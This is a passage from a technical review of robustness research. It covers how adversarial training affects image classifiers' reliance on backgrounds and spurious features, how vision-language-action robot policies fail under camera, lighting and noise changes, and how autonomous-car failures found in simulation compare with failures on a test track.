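The evidence is more favourable on whether resistance to pixel attacks itself carries over to unfamiliar pictures. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks to resist attacks on several kinds of picture, then attacked them on a kind they had not trained on. Some of the resistance carried over, but the amount did not clearly depend on how similar the pictures looked. Such a network may therefore remain resistant to attack in a new setting and still recognise fewer of the objects there. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) attributes this loss to a greater reliance on spurious features.

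## Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi report in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make networks rely more on spurious features. Many researchers expected the opposite. The prevailing argument, as they describe it, is that networks are vulnerable to pixel attacks because they depend on spurious patterns that an attacker can manipulate, so training against the attacks should remove that dependence. But this can only work for patterns that a small pixel change can alter.

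### Training sets built from one kind of feature

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on such patterns. It defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. The feature is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker adds to each picture the change δ, within the budget, that makes y · f(x + δ) as low as possible.

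Suppose the average is 0.3. If the attacker can lower each value by 0.1, the average falls to 0.2, which is still positive, so the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower each value by 0.5, the average falls to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong label, so it is useful but non-robust.

Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so the researchers used trained networks to separate them. They built a training set of robust features from CIFAR10 as follows:

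1. Harden a network with PGD, using an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training picture, say of a cat, and record the signals in the layer just before the hardened network's output.
3. Start from another training picture, chosen at random, and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same signals.
4. Label the result "cat", and do the same for every picture in the training set.

The new picture contains what the hardened network uses to recognise the cat. Anything else comes from the random starting picture and has no consistent link with the label. The researchers built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network's signals. They trained new networks on each set, without any attacks, and tested them on the original CIFAR10 test pictures.

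| Training | Unchanged pictures | L2 attack, budget 0.25 | L2 attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the data must be partly responsible for the vulnerability. Training on this robust set still gave much less protection than adversarial training did.

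Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They altered each cat picture, by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network would classify it as a deer, and then labelled it "deer". They likewise turned deer into "dog", and so on through the ten classes. A network trained on these pictures classified 43.7% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. If it had learned from what people can see in the training pictures, it would have classified unaltered pictures of deer as dogs, so its correct answers must have come from the faint changes. Accuracy was 63.3% when the researchers chose the new labels at random instead. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random labels.

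### Useful features and spurious ones

A non-robust feature is not necessarily spurious. The fine markings on a deer's coat are part of the deer, even if a small pixel change can imitate them. The networks did well on new pictures, so the patterns they learned can't just be accidents of the training set.

But this does not show that the patterns belong to the objects either. The CIFAR10 test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so a pattern in a typical background would pass the same test. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to comments on the paper, gives an example. A moderately accurate network might label green pictures "frog". A second network trained on those labels would learn the same association and do fairly well on the test pictures, even though a green background does not make an animal a frog.

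A later experiment suggests that adversarial perturbations can carry this kind of information. In the Waterbirds dataset, researchers pasted pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that networks trained on adversarial perturbations, much as in the mislabelled experiment, relied heavily on these backgrounds. In one result, the network misclassified every waterbird shown on land.

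Backgrounds can also be robust features under the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use. The meadow behind the cow is one, so adversarial training does not teach a network to ignore it.

### Objections to the experiments

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. His attack pushes a picture towards a wrong label for one network while pushing it towards the correct label for ten others trained on the same task. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the altered pictures fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. Pictures altered with ordinary PGD fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with mislabelled pictures using his own perturbations, accuracy on the true labels was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD.

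He also found that a network can be vulnerable even when its data should contain no non-robust features. The task was to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, which a simple classifier can do even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9. After training on 10,000 pictures, 10% of them with wrong labels, a ResNet-18 changed its answer on almost all test pictures when an attacker shifted the pixels by 0.01. The network had memorised the wrong labels, which made its boundary between the classes very irregular.

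In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can arise from such faults. They say they claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing the faults would not remove all of it. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this narrower claim.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the version with random labels, because a small push towards "deer" can also add a faint trace of a robust feature, and a network could learn from that trace. A linear classifier trained on this version using only ten provably robust features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR10 test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. With the fixed rule for wrong labels it reached only 6.8%, so the 43.7% result doesn't seem to depend on such leakage and is more trustworthy than the higher CIFAR10 figure.

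The usefulness of non-robust features may also depend on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets without labels, then added a simple classifier to test what the networks had learned. One method was contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar signals for altered versions of the same picture. On CIFAR10, networks trained this way kept 79% of their usual accuracy with the robust set and 43% with the non-robust set. The researchers call non-robust features shortcuts that work only for a particular kind of training. They also found that networks trained on the robust set had limited resistance to stronger attacks, so that set may contain fewer truly robust features than the table above suggests.

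### Changing the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested directly for reliance on backgrounds. In their main comparison, they compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same design. The 20 were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one of each design for each of five L2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five L∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

One test used ImageNet-9, a dataset in which researchers cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another picture of the same class. In the other, it is random. The background gap is the accuracy a network loses when same-class backgrounds are replaced with random ones.

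Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with L2 budgets had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same design, but only five of the ten trained with L∞ budgets did. Random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget by 18.9% of its value on matching backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

On Waterbirds, all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts when the background didn't match the bird. The loss generally grew with the budget. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network for this test, on the training set, in which 95% of the backgrounds match. The result therefore shows how easily the last layer could use background information already in the network, but not necessarily how much the network used it to classify ImageNet pictures.

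They also added noise either to the object or to its surroundings and compared the losses in accuracy. A network that loses relatively more accuracy from noise on the background relies relatively more on the background. L2 training shifted reliance towards the background on both datasets. L∞ training did so on RIVAL10, which has ten classes, but not on Salient ImageNet-1M, which has all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

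Lower accuracy is another possible explanation. The ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget scored 56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one, and *Corner Cases* (2025) cites earlier work in which less accurate models relied more on backgrounds. But the L∞ networks lost about as much accuracy as the L2 networks and showed a weaker effect, so accuracy alone can't explain the L2 results.

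The evidence from ObjectNet is weaker. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet and found that adversarial training lowered the ratio. The ratio stayed roughly constant when they used ImageNet-C instead, where corruptions affect the object and background alike. They conclude that the loss on ObjectNet occurs because ObjectNet breaks spurious correlations.

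But the ratio also falls for ordinary networks as they become less accurate. In the comparison by Liu, Dong and colleagues, this could explain most of an adversarially trained network's drop in performance on ObjectNet. The unusual viewpoints and rotations may account for some of the rest.

### Why the norm matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain the difference between the norms with a linear model, which predicts y by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. They separate the core features, which determine y, from the spurious ones. For a model with weights w, an attacker with budget ε can raise the error to

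|y − prediction| + ε · ‖w‖.

The norm used to measure the size of the weights, ‖w‖, depends on the norm that limits the attacker. With an L2 budget, ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights. With an L∞ budget, the attacker can change every feature by up to ε, so ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker does best to change only the feature with the largest absolute weight, and ‖w‖ is that absolute weight.

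In a simple example, a model predicts y from one core feature that equals y and one spurious feature that equals y plus an error of size n. With weights (1, 0), the model uses only the core feature, and its error is zero without an attack and ε under attack. With weights (0.5, 0.5), it averages the two features, so its error is 0.5n even without an attack.

| Attacker's norm | Worst error with (1, 0) | Worst error with (0.5, 0.5) | Averaging is better when |
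|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | ε | 0.5n + 0.5ε | n is below ε |
| L2 | ε | 0.5n + 0.707ε | n is below about 0.59ε |
| L∞ | ε | 0.5n + ε | never |

For L2, 0.707 is √(0.5² + 0.5²), and averaging helps when 0.5n is less than 0.293ε. If ε is 1 and n is 0.4, the worst error falls from 1 to about 0.91. Spreading the weight makes the attacker spread the budget, which reduces the error by more than the spurious feature adds. A smaller weight on the spurious feature can help even when n is larger. With n at 0.8 and weights of (0.9, 0.1), the worst error is about 0.99. If the weights add up to 1, putting some weight on the spurious feature can help as long as n is less than ε.

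Averaging the two features increases the model's error when the correlation breaks. Suppose the spurious feature is off by 4 in a new setting instead of by 0.4. Without any attack, the model that averages is off by 2, while the model that uses only the core feature is still exactly right.

An L∞ attacker can change both features by the full ε at once, so spreading the weight across them does not reduce the worst error if they have the same scale. If the spurious feature is three times as large, the model needs only a third of the weight to get the same signal from it. The worst error with equal reliance on both features is then 0.5n + 0.667ε, and the spurious feature helps when n is below about 0.67ε. In a photograph, a strongly contrasting background could be such a feature. The aircraft's shadow on the runway is also too strong a pattern for small pixel changes to remove.

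The example agrees with what Moayeri and colleagues claim for each norm, but their theorem alone does not prove those claims. It gives the worst-case loss for any norm and shows that this loss has a convenient mathematical form. They base their claims about which norms increase reliance on spurious features on a numerical solution of a five-feature example and an argument about how the attacker uses the perturbation budget. For L1 and L2, they also varied the number of features. They acknowledge that the model keeps core and spurious features entirely separate, which suits an object and its background better than, for example, an object's colour.

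The theory also doesn't explain all of their own results. In some tests on a wider version of ResNet-50, L∞ training seemed to *reduce* reliance on the background. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The paper studies linear classifiers on artificial data with one core and one spurious feature, varying how clearly each feature separates the classes and how often the two agree. L∞ perturbations improved accuracy on balanced data when the correlation was moderate, and also when it was strong if the core feature was easier to learn. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to learn, both L2 and L∞ perturbations reduced this accuracy.

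Wang and colleagues used a budget of only 0.01 in their main calculations, while the class averages lay between 0.5 and 3 from the midpoint. They left tests on real images to future work. They also point out that it is hard to measure how separable a feature is in real data, so nobody can yet use the theory to predict which way adversarial training will push a particular image classifier.

### A spurious feature that improves the score

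Moayeri and colleagues also tested whether a spurious feature can protect a network from pixel attacks. They tinted CIFAR10 pictures red for five of the classes and green for the other five, with up to 95% of the pictures following the rule, and trained ordinary networks on them. When the test pictures had the same tints, networks trained on a stronger correlation between tint and class were more accurate. This advantage was up to four times as large under attack as it was on unattacked pictures.

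The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget could not have removed it. The tint is artificial, but the researchers found much the same with real backgrounds in ImageNet-9. Networks they trained and tested on matching backgrounds did better under attack than those trained and tested on random ones, and the advantage was nearly always larger than on unattacked pictures.

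A network can therefore score better on a pixel test *because* it relies on a spurious feature. The test would reveal this reliance only if someone also changed the tint or the background, which is a change to the scene.

### From texture to shape

Other evidence seems to favour adversarial training. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave an ordinary ResNet-50 a picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. Its top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9% confidence. People tend to go by shape in such pictures. The same network design learned to rely on shape when the researchers trained it on ImageNet pictures whose altered styles made texture a poor guide to the label.

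Adversarial training has a similar effect, according to *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020). This makes sense because fine texture consists of small differences between nearby pixels, which an attacker can easily change, while an outline usually has strong contrast. It also fits with how well adversarially trained networks do on sketches, which have little background to mislead them.

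A network can rely more on shape and also more on backgrounds, because tests of shape and tests of backgrounds measure different things. The picture of the cat with elephant skin tests whether a network uses fine detail or broad form. A background test shows whether it uses the object or its surroundings, which also have broad forms. A shoreline or a band of blue water is at least as hard to remove by changing pixels as the outline of a duck. An adversarially trained network may use both the outline and the shoreline, and may need the shoreline more than an ordinary network does because it has learned to ignore the fine pattern of the feathers.

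If this is right, the effect of adversarial training should depend on how strong the spurious feature is. Training should reduce reliance on a faint feature, such as the noise of a particular camera sensor, but leave unchanged or increase reliance on a strong one. Moayeri and colleagues cite pneumonia detectors that relied on hospital-specific markers. A white marker on a dark X-ray would survive any small pixel change, so adversarial training would be a poor remedy there. The two findings would conflict only if adversarially trained networks also relied more on faint background textures. Testing this would require some backgrounds that differ only in fine texture and others that differ only in layout or colour.

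### Spurious features in recent work

Reliance on spurious features is still common. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) cites examples involving textures, backgrounds and medical data, and notes that a model's average accuracy can be high while its accuracy on some groups is unacceptably low. For example, a waterbird detector that relies only on the background would classify 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures correctly but miss every waterbird on land.

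Training data may matter more than adversarial training does. *Corner Cases* cites a study that ranked ImageNet pictures by their spurious cues and found that a model's reliance on such cues depended more on the data than on the training method. This agrees with the comparisons of natural photographs, in which training on varied web pictures did more for effective robustness than adversarial training did. The main background comparison could not measure the effect of other data because all 20 of its networks were trained on ImageNet.

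It is less clear whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise the object. Some repair methods retrain only the last layer, on the assumption that it has. However, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a simple task where the label depends on whether two inputs differ, a spurious feature competes with the true one during training and eventually suppresses it. The proof does not cover image classifiers, but if something similar happens in them, retraining the last layer may help less than expected.

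Changing the training pictures avoids that assumption. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* replaces adversarial perturbations with changes that make a picture look realistically like another class. On Waterbirds, training on these pictures raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 12% compared with ordinary training, and the networks focused more on the bird. Adversarial perturbations also alter pixels to change a network's output, but they don't have to change the bird in a way that people would recognise.

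## Robot arms under changed cameras, lighting and sensor noise

A robot arm trained on demonstrations can also come to rely on a spurious feature, such as the spot on the table where the soup always stood. Many such arms now run on vision-language-action policies, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the arm's next movements. Researchers often test these policies in LIBERO, a simulator with 40 household tasks, such as putting a packet of butter in a basket. A fixed camera films the whole scene, and some policies also use a second camera on the arm's wrist. Several policies complete more than 95% of the tasks when the scene looks much as it did in training.

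### Seven changes to the same tasks

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies on seven kinds of change, applied one at a time, with 2,000 altered tasks for each kind.

- **Camera.** They moved the fixed camera up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene by up to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Arm start.** They changed the angles of the arm's joints before it began, by a combined 0.1 to 0.5. If the unit is radians, the largest change is about 29 degrees.
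- **Layout.** They added unfamiliar objects or moved the object the arm had to pick up.
- **Lighting.** They changed the light's colour and direction, the highlights, and whether objects cast shadows.
- **Background.** They changed the surfaces of the walls, floor and table.
- **Wording.** A language model rewrote the instruction, so that a plate might become "the flat surface used for holding food".
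- **Sensor noise.** They blurred the finished pictures in one of four ways or added artificial fog. Despite the name, this category contains no independent noise on each pixel.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that six of the policies completed. OpenVLA is an open-source policy, and OpenVLA-OFT is a later version that also uses the wrist camera. π0 and π0-fast come from the company Physical Intelligence.

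| | No change | Camera | Arm start | Sensor noise | Layout | Lighting | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
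| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| Average loss, all ten policies | – | 62 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Moving the camera reduced the performance of all ten policies more than sensor noise did, but sensor noise hurt eight of them more than changes in lighting did. Scene changes as a group therefore rank neither above nor below image noise. The averages are also weighted towards one family of policies, because five of the ten are versions of OpenVLA or build on one.

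The wrist camera accounts for much of the difference between policies. With the fixed camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of the tasks, while the version without a wrist camera completed 16.8%. Fei and colleagues never moved the wrist camera on its mount, so its close-up view still resembled the training images. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore blanks out the wrist camera in training and testing to measure how much a policy depends on the position of the fixed camera.

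### How the ranking depends on the size of the change

A camera moved by 75 degrees and a blurred picture can't be measured on the same scale, so the ranking partly depends on how large Fei and colleagues made each change. *RoboSeed* (2026), which reports 80.0% success on LIBERO-Plus for a newer policy without extra training, also cautions that the categories differ in difficulty.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 kinds of change at three strengths on seven policies, including the newer π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. The table gives success rates at the mildest and strongest settings, each based on 200 runs.

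| Change, mildest to strongest | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Camera moved, from up to 5° and 1 cm to up to 15° and 5 cm | 68.5% → 31.5% | 58.5% → 29.5% | 63.0% → 29.0% |
| Motion blur, 5 to 15 pixels | 65.0% → 0.5% | 56.0% → 2.0% | 63.0% → 53.0% |
| Random noise on each pixel, standard deviation 0.01 to 0.05 | 74.0% → 70.0% | 64.5% → 56.0% | 66.0% → 63.5% |
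| Light intensity changed by 0.1 to 0.75 | 74.0% → 74.5% | 68.5% → 65.0% | 62.0% → 61.0% |

Strong motion blur hurt π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT more than the largest camera movement did, but the camera movement hurt GR00T-N1.7 much more than the blur did. "Image noise" is also too broad a category, because strengthening the random noise on each pixel did little further damage, while blur, which removes fine detail, made two of the policies almost useless.

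Comparing altered scenes with unchanged ones is less reliable than comparing one strength of a change with another, because something besides the changes themselves may have lowered success in the altered runs. π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% when the pictures were saved as JPEGs at quality 90, which people would hardly notice. It also did better with five extra objects on the table (93.0%) than with one (75.5%).

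Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, put most of their changes on a common scale by dividing each by a fixed unit for that parameter, such as 3.48 degrees for moving the camera sideways. They set the three levels at 2, 4 and 8 units. UniVLA completed 93.9% of tasks in ordinary scenes. At the highest level of change, it completed 88.8% with the lighting changed and 3.8% with the camera changed. Because they had to choose the units separately for each kind of change, 8 units of camera movement need not be as severe as 8 units of lighting. However, the gap between UniVLA's two results is so large that different units would probably not reverse it.

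The clearest evidence that the two weaknesses are separate comes from one policy, w²VLA. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) introduces it and tests it on LIBERO-Plus. Under sensor noise, w²VLA lost only 0.5 points and scored 88.1%, the highest of any policy in the comparison. When the camera was moved, it completed only 9.8% of the tasks. Tests on degraded images alone would therefore have made its vision seem very robust.

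Testing changes one at a time can also miss failures. Sawada and Kasahara ran each starting arrangement under six changes separately and then under all six together. At the mildest level, the policy VLA-JEPA failed 13.0% of the combined runs, and in three quarters of those failures it had succeeded under each change separately. Policies also sometimes completed a task under all six changes after failing it under one. For UniVLA at the mildest level, these two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall success rate, although 29% of the individual outcomes had changed.

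### Looking at the scene or replaying a movement

A policy trained on demonstrations from one camera can learn that a bowl in a certain part of the picture calls for a certain movement. That rule stops being correct when the camera moves. More crudely, the policy could recognise the task from the general look of the scene and repeat the movement from the demonstrations. Fei and colleagues blanked or altered the inputs to find out how much the policies were using them.

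Replacing all the camera pictures with black ones reduced success to almost zero. When only the fixed camera was blacked out, three policies with wrist cameras still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of their tasks. The policies therefore need pictures, but a close-up from the wrist camera is often enough. They could still be replaying memorised movements, because a policy that has to recognise the scene before repeating a movement would also fail if every picture were black.

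Adding unfamiliar objects lowered success only slightly for five of the ten policies, including π0 and UniVLA, but moving the target lowered it significantly. The researchers conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually is instead of what it looks like. The failures when the arm started in a different position support this conclusion, since a memorised movement that begins in the wrong place will also end in the wrong place.

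Instructions had surprisingly little effect on some tasks. OpenVLA-OFT put a named item in a basket about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one, though a blank instruction made it do much worse on longer tasks. When the instruction named a different item in the same scene, success fell to nearly zero. In the runs the researchers examined, the arm usually fetched the original item, for example picking up the alphabet soup when asked for the butter.

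In these tasks, the arrangement of the scene seems to be a spurious feature. It was paired with one target during training, so a policy could ignore the instruction and still succeed. An ordinary test repeats that pairing, so it cannot reveal the problem. Blurring the images cannot reveal it either, because a policy that still recognises the arrangement will fetch the same item as before.

Not every version of OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction, however. Chen and colleagues tested one trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks together, and its success rate fell to 0.5% when they added a single irrelevant clause to the instruction. The text clearly affected what that version did, even if the model interpreted the text poorly.

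Moving the target after the arm has started towards it would test replay more directly. The arm should change course if the policy is still using the camera images, but would carry on to the old position if the policy is replaying a movement.

### Pixel attacks on robot policies

The blur, fog and noise in these tests are random, so the results give little evidence of what an attacker could do. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an attacker with full access to a policy's weights could make the robot stop moving, whatever the instruction. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4/255.

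| | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 95.4% | 8.3% |
| SpatialVLA | 73.3% | 0% |
| π0 | 59.8% | 0% |

These are averages over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. Chen and colleagues' strongest random noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. That is three times the attacker's limit, yet π0.5 completed 70% of its tasks. Resistance to random noise is therefore no evidence of resistance to an attack, as earlier experiments with image classifiers also showed.

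Two other studies measured failed tasks instead of frozen policies. In *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), OpenVLA completed all six test runs on one group of tasks without an attack, five with a budget of 2/255, four with 4/255, two with 8/255 and none with 16/255. Six runs are too few for precise success rates, but they show a clear downward trend. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports success rates near 0% on some groups of tasks with a budget of 4/255.

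Moving the camera can be as damaging as a deliberate attack, since it left OpenVLA with 1.1% success. But these results don't show whether pixel attacks are worse than scene changes. The attacker knows the network's weights and searches for the worst picture, while Fei and colleagues chose their scenes without searching for the worst one. The outcomes also differ, because a policy that freezes on one picture has not necessarily failed a whole task.

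Comparing how the policies rank is no easier, because only OpenVLA and π0 were tested in both the freezing attack and LIBERO-Plus. π0 withstood the attack better and lost far less to sensor noise (15 points, compared with 57 for OpenVLA), but the two lost about the same amount when the camera moved (78 and 75). These results are consistent with camera movement exposing a separate weakness, but they are very weak evidence for it because they cover only two policies, which differ in many other ways.

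*Eva-VLA* (2025) searches for the scene in which a model performs worst, varying the position of objects, the lighting and patches placed in the scene. It tests OpenVLA, UniVLA and π0.5.

### Training on varied scenes

Fei and colleagues also tried to fix the failures by taking the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of tasks and training it further on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. The figures below differ slightly from the earlier ones because they come from the final version of the test, which leaves out tasks that most policies had solved.

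| | Before | After | In the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | Yes |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | Extra objects only |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | Yes |
| Arm start | 21.7% | 30.3% | No |

Training on the new data nearly eliminated failures from changed camera views, though the training cameras were only 5 degrees away from the test ones. The new data didn't vary the arm's starting position. Success on tasks that did rose by 8.6 points, but the policy still failed about 70% of them. The new data also left out moved targets. The layout score combines moved targets with extra objects, so it doesn't show whether the policy improved on moved targets.

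The source of the new training data limits what the camera result proves. The data came from replaying the original demonstrations' recorded movements in the altered scenes and keeping the runs that succeeded, so each new camera view came with a movement the policy had already learned. Training on such data could teach a policy to find the object from any angle, but it could equally teach it to recognise the task from any angle and repeat the old movement. A test that moved the camera and the target together would show which it had learned. Retraining AlexNet on 30 digital objects left a similar doubt about what the network had learned.

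Other studies also found that fixes for one kind of disturbance help little with others. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine policies on changes to the robot's hardware, such as a drifting calibration or worn gripper pads, and found that training on visual changes did not help with faults that leave the camera pictures unchanged. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that making policies robust to visual disturbances did not make them more robust to changes in other inputs or in the arm's actions.

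Broader training helps with several weaknesses at once. *TBD-VLA* (2026) found that large-scale pretraining raised a policy's success by 58 points when the camera moved, 28 under sensor noise and 25 under newly worded instructions. Varied training data also helped image classifiers handle new photographs.

Failures caused by a change in the arm's starting position can also be fixed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success when the starting position changes and 87.8% over all of LIBERO-Plus, slightly ahead of π0.5. Its method gives more weight in training to errors relevant to the arm's actions, but the paper states that this does not solve the problem of changed viewpoints. By contrast, the OpenVLA-OFT model that Fei and colleagues retrained copes with a moved camera but usually fails when the arm starts somewhere new.

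## Simulated failures and physical attacks on real roads

Most of the cars, aircraft and robot arms in the earlier tests failed in simulators, which only approximate real sensors, brakes and roads. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether failures found this way also happen to a real car. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and searched it for situations in which a simulated car came too close to a pedestrian. They then staged some of those situations at the site, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The car, a Lincoln MKZ, ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software.

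### From 1,294 simulations to 23 runs on a track

In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. A Scenic program varied three parameters: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long the stop lasts (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre, so a car that barely meets this requirement can come very close to the pedestrian.

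About 2% of the 1,294 simulations broke the requirement. The researchers plotted the specification margin against the parameters and chose seven tests for the track. Two had failed in simulation (F), three had passed but lay close to failures in the plot (M), and two had passed and were surrounded by other passes (S). The researchers avoided a second group of failures, in which the pedestrian waited a long time, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

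| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Track runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

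On the track, the car broke the requirement in 5 of the 8 runs of tests that had failed in simulation (62.5%) and hit the dummy in one of them. It met the requirement in 14 of the 15 runs of tests that had passed in simulation (93.3%). If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, but they repeat only seven tests, so they are not fully independent.

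Searching in simulation saved a lot of work. Setup at the track took eight people half a day, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes, so running all 1,294 tests there would have taken over 200 hours. The selected tests produced six failures, whereas 23 randomly chosen tests would have produced about half a failure on average if the car failed as rarely on the track as in simulation.

Looking at neighbouring tests also helped. In the simulation of M3, the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, farther than in S1. By margin alone, M3 was among the safest of the seven, but it lay near failures in the plot, and in one track run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy.

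### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

The same test could end very differently on the track. One run of F1 ended in the collision, while in another the car never came within 6 metres of the dummy. One likely reason was timing, because the equipment could not start the dummy automatically. Someone started a countdown when the car moved off and released the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. Errors in the car's GPS position could also have shifted its starting point.

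To see how much of the mismatch remained without the timing errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five more times, using the timings recorded on the track. They measured the largest gap between two drives on a scale where being a metre off at one point, or a second late throughout, counts as 1. The real and simulated drives differed by 5 to 11 on average, and repeated simulations of the same run by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation between repeated simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. The researchers conclude that the simulator is not yet accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

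They also replayed the recordings of the six unsafe runs to look for likely causes. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it kept switching between giving way and going first.

Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so the one failure of perception was not a camera failure. The experiment is good evidence that a search in simulation can find situations a real car handles badly, but little evidence about whether a camera network that fails on rendered shadows or cars will also fail on real ones.

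### Stop signs seen from a moving car

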